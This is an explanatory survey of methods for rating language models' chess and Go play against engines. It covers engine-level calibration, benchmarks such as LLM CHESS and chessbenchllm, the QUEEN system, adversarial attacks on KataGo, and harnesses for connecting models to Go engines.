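Handicap stones are also unequal steps. In a one-stone handicap, Black just moves first and White gets little or no komi. A fair komi is about 7 points and compensates for half the value of a move, so a whole extra move is worth about 14. With two stones and no komi, Black therefore has an advantage of roughly 21 points, or a stone and a half. If a model wins half its games with nine stones, a tester can say that the model is eight or nine ranks below the engine, provided that it uses the stones as well as a human player would.

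### Checking the steps

The simplest check on a ladder of engine levels is to play neighbouring levels against each other. If they are 125 points apart, the stronger level should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-125/400}} \approx 67\%$$

A thousand games without draws would measure this score to within about three percentage points, or about 23 rating points. More distant levels also need testing, because small errors in the steps between levels can add up. Dragon's levels 1 and 5 are supposed to be 500 points apart, so level 5 should score about 95% against level 1.

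Stockfish's skill levels are unevenly spaced in rating. The ratings that Junkin and Nathanson used rise from 1320 at level 0 to 2788 at level 10. Level 5 is 281 points above level 4, but level 10 is only 86 points above level 9. Level 5 should therefore score about 83% against level 4, and level 10 about 62% against level 9. A tester who assumed equal spacing from level 0 to level 10 would rate level 5 at 2054 instead of 2203.

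A model's results can also be used to check a ladder of engine ratings. The table converts Kolasani and colleagues' published scores into each model's lead over the engine, in rating points. If the ladder is accurate, each model's lead should fall by 125 points from one row to the next, apart from chance variation.

| Dragon level | Listed rating | o3 (low) score | Implied lead | Grok 3 Mini (high) score | Implied lead |
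|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | +261 | 51.5% | +10 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | +170 | 48.5% | −10 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | +198 | 41.2% | −62 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | +133 | 38.2% | −84 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | +163 | 25.0% | −191 |

From level 1 to level 5, o3's lead falls by 98 rating points and Grok's by 201, when the listed ratings imply that both should fall by 500. With about 33 games per level, the 95% margins are roughly 200 points for o3's drop and 180 for Grok's, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Timeouts may have flattened o3's results, but they are less likely to explain Grok's, since only OpenAI's models timed out often. The lower Dragon levels are probably much closer in strength than their listed ratings suggest, at least for language models. The higher levels do become harder, as o3 scored only one point in 33 games against level 10.

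Playing the levels against each other would help explain the pattern. If level 5 scored 95% against level 1, the listed ratings would be right for games between engines, but the difference between levels would have less effect on a language model's results, perhaps because the weaker levels make subtle errors that another engine exploits and a language model does not. If level 5 scored only 75%, the listed ratings would be wrong.

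### Computers, clocks and strange mistakes

An engine that thinks for a fixed time examines more positions on a faster computer and plays better. CCRL corrects for this by adjusting its time limits to match one reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K. Limiting the engine to a fixed number of nodes or visits removes most of the problem, because the engine then does the same work on any machine. The tester still has to use the same version and network file, since a newer Stockfish may play better than an older one with the same hundred nodes.

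Speed affects Stockfish's low skill levels less than one might expect, because the engine chooses its weak move at a set depth and extra time does not improve the choice. Level 10 chooses at depth 11, which a full-strength search reaches in 132 milliseconds in an example in Stockfish's documentation. A level's rating can still depend on the time control, because the opponents used to calibrate it play better with more time.

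Even an accurate rating can mislead if the engine's mistakes are unlike a person's. A weak human usually plays sensible moves in simple positions and goes wrong when there is a lot to calculate. A weakened Stockfish can play several excellent moves and then a pointless one because of the random bonus. In the forum thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Uri Blass described a game in which the Lichess version missed a checkmate in one move and later lost to a beginner.

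This matters when a tester presents a model's rating as a human level. A model that plays safe moves and waits could do well against an engine that gives pieces away at random, then struggle against people with the same rating, who rarely do so. Conversely, a model that loses track of the board in complicated positions may do worse against an engine whose good moves are very strong than against people with the same rating. Human-imitating networks are better anchors for estimating a human level. Testing against both kinds of engine would show how much a model's rating depends on the opponent's style.

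### Below the lowest level

UCI_Elo cannot go below 1320 because that is the estimated strength of Skill Level 0, Stockfish's weakest. A reply in the developers' discussion *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?* gives the same explanation for an earlier minimum. Many language models are weaker than this. Dragon's ratings go down to 250, at level 1, and Kolasani and colleagues extended the scale by having a random player play 1,000 games against each of levels 1 to 4. They rated the random player at −122. Another reply in the Stockfish discussion cites a forum post to claim that a random player has an Elo of 1200. That guess, which was not based on games, is hard to believe on any scale where ordinary beginners are rated in the hundreds.

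The ratings in Bhaskar and colleagues' paper include a clear case of extrapolation. C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess, lost all 32 of its games against opponents rated 1978 or higher and received a rating of 514. A record of only losses has no best-fitting rating, so the number must come from some added rule or limit. Two stripped-down versions of the researchers' own model also received 514.

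Bhaskar and colleagues mark these entries with an asterisk, and they are not measurements. The 32 losses only put an upper limit of about 1800 on C1-4B's rating on this scale, with 95% confidence and ignoring draws. Its rating could be 1500 or 200, and narrowing that down would require adding weaker opponents.

### Where the strongest engines fail

KataGo's rating comes from results against other strong players, and it does not guarantee good play in every position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclic attack*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It tempts KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, and then captures the whole ring while KataGo fails to see the danger. With only 600 visits of its own, the attacking program got these results:

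| KataGo's search | KataGo's usual strength | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Top 100 in Europe | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 visits | Superhuman | 97.3% |
| 10 million visits | Superhuman | 72% |

The figure for no search comes from a version of KataGo that the researchers had patched against an earlier, simpler attack. More search helped but did not solve the problem.

The attacker was not a strong Go player. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The test was flawed because the attacker chose its moves as if Wang would play like KataGo with one visit. The researchers still expect that it would have lost even with an accurate model of Wang, since it did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

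People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the program's games and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS. In another game, Pelrine beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

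Other engines, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the type of neural network these engines share, so they built a new engine on a different type. The original attacker beat it in only 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new engine, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Testing a model against several modern engines therefore gives limited protection, because they may all share the weakness.

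KataGo also makes smaller errors in the endgame. Late in a game, the board can break up into regions that do not affect one another. Combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, can determine the perfect order of play in some of these endgames, and KataGo does not always find it. Such an error may lose only a point, but a point can decide a close game. KataGo's choice of move is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the move is best.

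In 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-rated Go player, took a two-stone handicap against an AI opponent and won two of the three games. The result suggests that two stones are about enough to close the gap between the best human and the strongest Go programs. Three games are very weak evidence, however, since a player with only a 30% chance in each game would win at least two of them about 22% of the time. Go has an advantage over chess for comparing engines with people, because handicap stones are a standard way to make a game between a person and a superhuman engine close.

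### When results go in a circle

The attacks on KataGo create a loop like the ones that Zhou and colleagues looked for among language models. The attacker beats KataGo, the novice beats the attacker, and KataGo would certainly beat the novice. Such results are non-transitive, and single ratings cannot fit them because the rating differences around any loop must add up to zero:

$$(R_A - R_K) + (R_K - R_N) + (R_N - R_A) = 0$$

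Here A is the attacker, K is KataGo and N is the novice. The attacker's 97.3% score implies a first difference of about +620. The other two differences should also be positive, because KataGo is stronger than the novice and the novice beat the attacker, so the three cannot add up to zero. If all three wins were equally one-sided, the best-fitting ratings would be equal, and they would predict a 50% score in each pairing, even though each result is nearly certain.

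If the attacker were rated only against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it would come out hundreds of points above a superhuman engine. A language model is unlikely to discover the attack by accident, but Pelrine learned it from game records, and a model that had read one of the public descriptions might try it too. A tester can easily reduce this risk by looking through the games for rings of captured stones and including opponents of a different kind, such as GNU Go or ranked human players.

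Milder loops are harder to spot. For example, one model may play openings well but fail to win won endgames, while another plays openings badly but wins those endgames. Testing against an engine that is weak in endgames will raise the second model's score relative to the first's. Each model's rating therefore depends somewhat on which engines the tester chose, which is a reason to report the score against each opponent as well as the final rating.

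### What a poor anchor can still do

A defender of engine ratings can reply that most of these problems affect only the absolute ratings. If a tester believes an engine is rated 1500 when it is really 1300, every model's rating will be 200 points too high, but the models' order and the gaps between them will stay the same. For tracking progress, an engine that stays the same is more useful, even if its rating is doubtful, than an accurately rated engine that changes with every release.

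The reply works if every model plays the same opponents. It can fail when models play different engine levels and the rating gaps between those levels are wrong, as in the Dragon results. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 67.7% against level 1 and 57.7% against level 2. Grok 3 Mini did worse against both, scoring 51.5% and 48.5%. But o3-mini played only those two levels, while Grok 3 Mini played all five.

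Using the method that Kolasani and colleagues applied, including their 35-point correction for playing Black, the ratings come out as follows:

| Games counted | o3-mini (high) | Grok 3 Mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 only | 438 | 348 |
| All games played | 438 | 456 |

Grok gains 108 points and overtakes o3-mini because it also played levels 3 to 5, which seem easier than their listed ratings suggest. The 90-point gap in the first row could be chance, so the table does not prove that o3-mini is the better player. It does show that the choice of opponents can reverse a ranking even when the engine has not changed. Testing all the models against the same levels would prevent this. To keep the anchor stable for later models, a tester should also record the engine's version, network file, skill setting and search limit.

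## Chess: full games against rated engines

### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text, unlike chat models, which are further trained to answer messages. Within days Slatton (2023) posted that it played chess at about 1800 Elo. It had beaten Stockfish at a level Slatton put at 1700, lost respectably at a level put at 2000, and never tried an illegal move. Carlini, a computer security researcher who plays casually, found that the model played better than he did, while GPT-4 could not finish a full game without illegal moves.

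These reports were based on few games, so *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) ran 878 on a budget of $100. In 439 of them, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played from the normal starting position against Stockfish 16, which was set to skill levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The prompt was the header of an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far, so that the model would naturally continue with the next move. Acher estimated the model's rating at about 1750. This figure depends on the estimated ratings of Stockfish's skill levels, which Acher warned applied to one particular version of the engine.

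In 70 of the 439 games, or 16%, the model produced something other than a legal move. Acher's list of these failures shows that few were mistakes about where the pieces stood:

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0", the notation for a White win, or the start of it | 53 |
| A pawn promotion without the letter for the new piece | 6 |
| The start of a written comment | 5 |
| A move that was impossible on the board | 6 |

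Acher used Stockfish to check 48 games in which the model played Black and wrote "1-0", the score for a White win. White had a forced checkmate in 19 of them and an advantage of more than five pawns in another 25. The model was in effect resigning lost games, as human players often do. Impossible moves ended only about 1.4% of the games.

The other OpenAI models did much worse. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, produced illegal moves in 72 of 73 games and never lasted beyond move 20. Acher also found GPT-4 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 far more brittle than the instruct model, and concluded that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. This is plausible, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct differ in more than chat training.

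A year later the blogger Dynomight repeated the comparison with a wider range of models. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could compete with Stockfish on its lower settings. Dynomight then raised GPT-4o to almost the same level by changing the prompt, according to Willison (2024). At least some of the chat models' weakness therefore came from the prompting.

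Chat models given an ordinary chat prompt played poorly in 2024. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin tested 13 of them against a player that chose legal moves at random, and none won a game. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, drew 93% of its games. Saplin also found that a random player with White beats another random player in 10.5% of games, while Stockfish beats a random player every time, in 32 moves on average, even with a time limit of a tenth of a millisecond. Saplin did not test GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct because it is a completion model and the test requires a chat dialogue.

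### LLM CHESS: a random opponent, then an engine

Kolasani and colleagues, including Saplin, turned this test into *LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025. On each turn the model starts a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, and it can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or uses ten exchanges without moving. A game that reaches 100 moves per side is a draw.

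Each model first played 30 games against the random player. The researchers used this stage as a cheap gate, to find out which models could finish a game at all before paying for games against an engine. They separated reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out long working before answering, from the rest:

| How the games ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
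| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model lost through invalid replies | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Invalid replies account for some, but not most, of the difference. Among games that reached a normal end, the reasoning models won about 60% and the others about 2.5%. Non-reasoning models that could follow the instructions typically shuffled their pieces until the move limit. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, drew 29 of its 30 games. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, was the only model to win all 30.

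The averages overstate both groups' performance because they leave out 35 models that scored zero. At least four of those were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Counting them would lower the reasoning group's win rate from 45.4% to about 36%. The non-reasoning group does not include GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is probably the best chess player among non-reasoning models.

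The researchers also had Stockfish grade the moves in these games, counting as a blunder any move that reduced the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini at its medium setting. The opponent moved at random and so seldom punished a blunder, which is why even GPT-4.1-mini was rarely checkmated.

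Eight configurations of four reasoning models then played Dragon. Kolasani and colleagues gave o3 on its low setting a rating of 758. The other ratings below come from applying their method, including the 35 points they add for playing Black, to their published scores.

| Model and reasoning setting | Dragon levels | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | 1–5 and 10 | 197 | 758 |
| Grok 3 Mini (high) | 1–5 | 169 | 456 |
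| o3-mini (high) | 1–2 | 57 | 438 |
| o4-mini (high) | 1–2 | 49 | 408 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 1 | 40 | 311 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 1 | 38 | 211 |
| o4-mini (low) | 1 | 33 | 140 |
| o3-mini (low) | 1 | 33 | −85 |

Only o3 rated above the average chess.com player, whose rating is 611. The lowest rating in the table is barely above the random player's −122.

A single rating fits o3's results poorly. The last column of the next table gives the rating each score would imply if o3 had played only that level, before the correction for colour.

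| Dragon level | Listed rating | o3 (low) score | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 511 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 545 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 698 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 758 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 913 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 771 |

o3's rating appears to be about 500 or about 900, depending on the opponent. Timeouts cannot explain the difference, because o3 at its low setting had none against Dragon. The difference is consistent with the suspicion that the lower Dragon levels differ less in strength than in listed rating. The level 10 result does not settle which end of the range is right, because it rests on a single point in 33 games. A cautious estimate places o3 between a beginner and an average online player, well below a club player.

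At its high setting, o4-mini ran out of time in 14 of 63 games. Kolasani and colleagues state that they counted timeouts against Dragon as losses, but their table of scores covers only the 49 games that o4-mini finished. Counting the timeouts as losses would lower its rating from 408 to about 316.

Newer models have since joined the project's public leaderboard, and by September 2025 Saplin reported that the latest, such as GPT-5, could beat an average chess.com player. In its June 2026 version, the LLM Chess leaderboard calculates ratings from games against Dragon and the random player together. This lets it rate models that have never played an engine, but the two sets of games imply different ratings. If only games against the random player counted, o3 (low), which scored 96.3% in 41 of them, would be rated about 480, and Grok 3 Mini (high) would drop from 456 to about 234. Strong models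 draw some of these games because they fail to checkmate the random player before the move limit, and each draw lowers their Elo rating. Models that have played mostly the random player may therefore be underrated compared with those that have played Dragon.

### QUEEN: a language model with an engine network attached

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton published a study of QUEEN, a system that chooses a chess move and explains it in English. Its language model is SmolLM3-3B, which is small, general-purpose and has little or no training on chess. Extra connecting layers let it read the internal state of a near-superhuman Leela Chess Zero network.

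The researchers first trained only the connections, using computer-generated questions about which piece stood where, which moves were legal and how the board would look several moves later. They then had GPT-5.6-Sol write analyses of 15,000 positions, discarded those that recommended illegal or bad moves, and trained on the remaining analyses, about 8,602, to produce the seed model.

Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. In each round, the model proposed three moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. A second language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. If Stockfish rated the merged explanation's main line at least as highly as the original, the explanation became training data for the next round. The model learned to produce in one step an analysis that had previously required a small search.

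Each system played 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on the Lichess scale. Two of the four games began with 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and two with 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6, and the players swapped colours between the two games with each opening. The researchers would have liked more games, but GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15 a game. The margins in this table are calculated from the engines' ratings and ignore draws.

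| Player | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | ±160 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (high) | 2201 | ±175 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | 2071 | ±175 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (high) | 1822 | ±225 |

The 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol is well within the margin of error. Even against engines exactly as strong as the model, 32 games would give a margin of about ±120 for each rating and ±170 for the difference. Five of the eight engines were more than 200 points stronger than either model, so the margin on the difference is closer to ±250. On the Elo curve, the gap corresponds to about three points in score over 32 games. Gemini is more likely than not the better player, but these games alone can't establish it.

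QUEEN's lead of about 500 points over Gemini is much too large to be chance. Its strength relative to human players is less certain. Bhaskar and colleagues describe it as playing at the level of a typical Grandmaster, based on the Grandmasters' median Lichess blitz rating of 2730. With a margin of ±160, QUEEN could be anywhere from the level of the median International Master, at 2560, to somewhat stronger than the median Grandmaster. Their claim that it surpasses all frontier models covers the three in the table. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before.

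#### Where QUEEN's strength comes from

The seed model was rated 1782, and the ratings after the seven rounds were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The dip after the fifth round could be noise, but the total gain of 915 points is too large to be. GPT-5.6-Sol's help at the start was unnecessary. When the researchers replaced its analyses with template sentences based on Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation rules, the seed model started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the original.

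The engine network was essential. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed it from the seed model and gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares instead, that version lost every game and received the floor rating of 514. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full seed model. A version that kept the network but skipped the question-and-answer training was also rated 514 and scored 1.3% on the puzzles. QUEEN's rating therefore measures how well a language model and a chess network play together, not how well a small language model can play by itself.

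The researchers tested whether QUEEN merely copies the network's move and invents a reason for it, using 1,000 positions that each had at least five almost equally good moves. QUEEN chose the network's top move in 46.2% of them and another of its top five in 39.1%, so it does not simply copy. But with so many good moves available, it could depart from the network's choice without playing a much worse move. The test does not show how often QUEEN would find the right move when only one works and the network has missed it.

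#### The position tests

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage points, according to a Stockfish search of a million nodes. They measured how often the model's first move was not a mistake and how often its whole predicted line of play contained no mistakes.

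| Model | Puzzles: first move | Puzzles: whole line | Ordinary: first move | Ordinary: whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| C1-4B | 43.2% | not tested | 38.8% | not tested |

The first-move figures put the models in the same order as the games and help explain the size of the rating gaps. In ordinary positions, QUEEN leads Gemini by eight percentage points. Over a 40-move game, the rates in those positions would mean about one mistake for QUEEN, more than four for Gemini and about five for Sol, and a single mistake can be enough to lose against a strong engine.

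The whole-line scores are much closer together. With 1,000 positions, QUEEN's 1.9-point lead over Gemini on the puzzles could be due to chance. The prompt for the Gemini and GPT models also let them choose the length of the line, and a shorter line has fewer moves to get wrong. These scores therefore support the claim that QUEEN looks further ahead less strongly than the claim that it picks better moves.

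QUEEN's explanations were less impressive than its play. For correct use of chess concepts, GPT-5.6-Sol gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. Sol may have graded itself leniently, but that would not explain Gemini's lead over QUEEN. QUEEN sometimes chose an excellent move and then described a fork or an outpost that was not there.

### Ratings of current models

The widest set of recent ratings comes from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public table with 141 entries in mid-November 2026. Its fixed opponents are two Maia networks, the search engine Eubos and a random player. Each model sees the FEN line, a drawing of the board and the moves so far. According to chessbenchllm, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. These are some of the entries, in order of the models' release:

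| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 6 | −82 to 95 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 51 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 18 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 |
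| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 55 | 501 | 359 to 643 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | July 2026 | 23 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models, but its interval overlaps those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, had no entry yet. The site converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to roughly 2132 on the FIDE scale, GPT-6 Astra's to 1763 and Claude Fable 5.2's to 1652, based on a survey of players who have both kinds of rating. If these conversions are about right, the best general-purpose model plays like a strong club player, below the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title.

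Ratings based on very few games are unreliable. Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting ranks sixth in the table, with a rating of 2101, after playing one game, which it lost. The site's author expects the models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at noticing and exploiting a repeated weakness. Nobody has tested that prediction with a large set of rated games between current models and people.

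Ratings have risen over the long term, but not steadily. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had the highest rating of any general-purpose model for two years. The chat models of 2023 and 2024 were hundreds of points weaker, and many of them rank below the random player because they forfeit games by making illegal moves. Reasoning models then closed the gap, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in November 2025.

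A company's newer model can also play worse than its older one. GPT-5.5 is more than 900 points below the older GPT-5.1, and their intervals are far from overlapping, so a general improvement in a model's abilities evidently does not guarantee better chess. At the top, Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, is only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, a difference that could easily be chance. The cost changed more, falling from about $3.95 a game to $0.35.

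### Why the ratings do not form one curve

The best-known chess ratings for language models are 1750 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023, 758 for o3 in 2025 and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol in 2026. The fall of 992 points and the rise of 1,313 come mostly from switching between three sets of opponents and rules. On chessbenchllm, which has rated all three models, the fall is 309 points and the rise 253, and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct are about equal.

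Ratings differ between benchmarks even for a player that moves at random, whose strength never changes. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani and colleagues measured the random player at −122 against Dragon, while chessbenchllm assigns it 400, the lowest rating that Lichess allows. The ratings of o3 include 758, 1334 and 1686, the last of which Kaggle's organisers published.

If two scales differed only in their starting point, one could subtract a constant and join them. The three models that both Bhaskar and colleagues and chessbenchllm have rated at the same reasoning setting show why this fails:

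| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2201 | 2178 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (high) | 2071 | 1587 | 484 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (high) | 1822 | 735 | 1,087 |

No single constant fits all three rows. The gap between Gemini and Sol is 130 points in one study and 591 in the other, a difference somewhat larger than the studies' error margins can explain. The gap between Gemini and Luna is 379 points in one and 1,443 in the other, a difference far outside those margins. The prompt could be the cause, since Bhaskar and colleagues asked for a full written analysis and chessbenchllm requires a single move. The handling of illegal moves, the fixed openings or the choice of engines could also matter. Whatever the cause, it affected Sol's rating far more than Gemini's, and Luna's most of all.

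Researchers who train their own chess language models have the same difficulty. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed how they estimate ratings and found that about a third of the papers used Elo, about a third Glicko-2 and about a third BayesElo. Some researchers tested their models against three Stockfish levels and others against a large pool of engines, with 100 to 1,000 games per opponent.

Ratings from different closed pools are even harder to compare. *Game Arena* (2026), a September paper on Google's platform, rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1325 and Grok 4 at 773, and reported that the weaker models made more errors and more illegal moves as their games went on. In November, Plomecka and colleagues published new ratings for 39 models on the platform, with the weakest model set at zero. They rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 1648, GPT-6 Astra at 1437 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1315. Because the two papers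 used different pools, the closeness of Claude Fable 5.2's 1315 to Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 doesn't show that the two models play about equally well.

Rating gaps between models are more consistent across the two tables than the ratings themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 211 points in the November pool and by 247 on chessbenchllm, and GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 122 and 129 points respectively. Such close agreement is partly luck, because two of the chessbenchllm ratings are based on so few games. But two separate sets of games, one with engines as anchors and one without, put the three models in the same order, which is better evidence about them than either table alone.

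## Go: full games and KataGo as the yardstick

Public tables such as chessbenchllm give new models a chess rating within weeks of release, but Go has no equivalent. The published evidence comes from one language model that researchers trained to play Go, a small amateur tournament between general-purpose models, and several tests that stop short of a full game. None of this evidence provides a Go rating for a current general-purpose model.

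### Why Go is hard to follow as text

People usually compare the sizes of Go and chess by raising the number of choices per move to the power of the number of moves in a game. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes about 250 choices and 150 moves for Go, and 35 choices and 80 moves for chess. That gives about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²⁴ of chess. No program searches more than a tiny fraction of the possible games in either case. A language model also has the more basic problem of knowing what is on the board.

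Until the first capture, a list of Go moves is also a list of the stones on the board, which makes it easier to follow than a chess record. A single capturing move can remove a dozen stones played at different times, but their coordinates stay in the list. A model that treats the list as the current position will then include stones that have been captured.

A drawing of the board avoids this problem. In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew white stones as `o`, black stones as `#` and empty points as dots, and labeled the rows and columns. They also numbered the most recent moves. A plain drawing doesn't show whether the ko rule forbids a recapture, because that depends on earlier positions.

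Legal moves are easier to find in Go than in chess, since almost every empty point is legal. Avoiding illegal moves is therefore weaker evidence that a model understands the position. The long list of legal moves is also less helpful in a prompt. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) counted about 296 legal points per position in the middle of strong amateur games.

Finishing a game takes judgement too. A model that passes too early gives up points, and one that never passes may fill in its own territory until its groups die. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead, or unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. A tester can avoid relying on this agreement by using Chinese rules, which count a player's stones as well as the empty points they surround. Under these rules, capturing dead stones doesn't lower the capturing player's score,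 so the game can continue until nothing is in dispute.

### Connecting a model to an engine

Most Go programs accept commands in the Go Text Protocol, or GTP. A tester needs only a few of them to run a game:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `boardsize 19` | Sets up a 19 by 19 board |
| `komi 7.5` | Gives White 7.5 points |
| `play black Q16` | Places a black stone at Q16 |
| `genmove white` | Makes the engine choose and play a move for White |
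| `final_score` | Returns the result, such as `W+12.5` |

A language model does not use GTP by default, so a small program has to pass moves between the model and the engine. It sends the model the position, extracts a coordinate from the reply, and passes it to the engine with a `play` command. If the engine rejects the move as illegal, the program can ask the model again or end the game. If the engine accepts the move, the program sends `genmove`, adds the engine's move to the record, and prompts the model for its next move.

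The chess software that Kolasani and colleagues built could be a template for the interface through which the language model plays Go. It lets the model view the board, list the legal moves or make a move, and it answers an illegal move with an error message and the current position. A Go version would also need actions for passing and resigning, and would have to report any point that the ko rule forbids.

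### Measuring players who lose every game

A record of only losses gives no finite rating, but Go offers several ways to get more information from a weak player.

The simplest option is a smaller board. Beginners often play on 9 by 9 or 13 by 13 boards, which have 81 and 169 points instead of 361. The games are shorter and cheaper to run, and the model has fewer stones to keep track of. But a rating on a small board does not carry over to the full one, where a player has to weigh distant parts of the board against each other.

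KataGo is also a hard opponent on a small board. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested game-playing programs developed with the help of language models against KataGo on a 13 by 13 board. The best of them scored 2.2% against KataGo limited to one visit, which corresponds to a gap of about 660 points on the chess curve. The same kind of program scored 4.9% against 20 visits and 15.0% against 200, although more visits should make KataGo stronger. The last figure has a margin of ±9.2 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the pattern. A tester would need to find out why the scores rose with the number of visits before using these settings as anchors.

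Handicap stones can close a larger gap, although nine stones are not enough to give a beginner an even game against KataGo at full strength. If each stone is worth about one rank, a 9 dan giving nine stones is an even match for a 1 kyu, and KataGo is stronger than any amateur 9 dan. For a weaker model, the tester can combine handicap stones with a weaker anchor. A 5-kyu opponent giving nine stones should be an even match for a 14 kyu.

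The value of the handicap stones in points is also uncertain. When Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in July 2026, the newspaper 羊城晚报 put the advantage at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Lantz's *go lives* gives 18 or 19 points for the same handicap, and the rule of thumb of 14 points per extra move gives 21.

The final margin gives more detail than the result alone. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. If the stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12.5 points in one game and 5.5 in the other. Similarly, a model that loses to an engine by 40 points has probably played better than one that loses by 180. However, no standard formula converts margins into ratings, and a player who is behind may take risks that turn a small loss into a large one.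 Margins are most useful for comparing models that played the same opponent under the same rules.

### An amateur tournament in 2025

Victor Zommers connected four language models to GTP for a talk to the London branch of PyData, a programmers' community. Zommers, in *LLM Go Tournament*, also included KataGo and Wally, a tiny program from 1981 that follows seven patterns and plays at about 30 kyu. A player that made too many illegal moves, with a limit of three per game, lost automatically. Zommers also estimated the margin from the last position on the board. These are the results between the language models:

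| Pairing | Games won | Average lead on the board |
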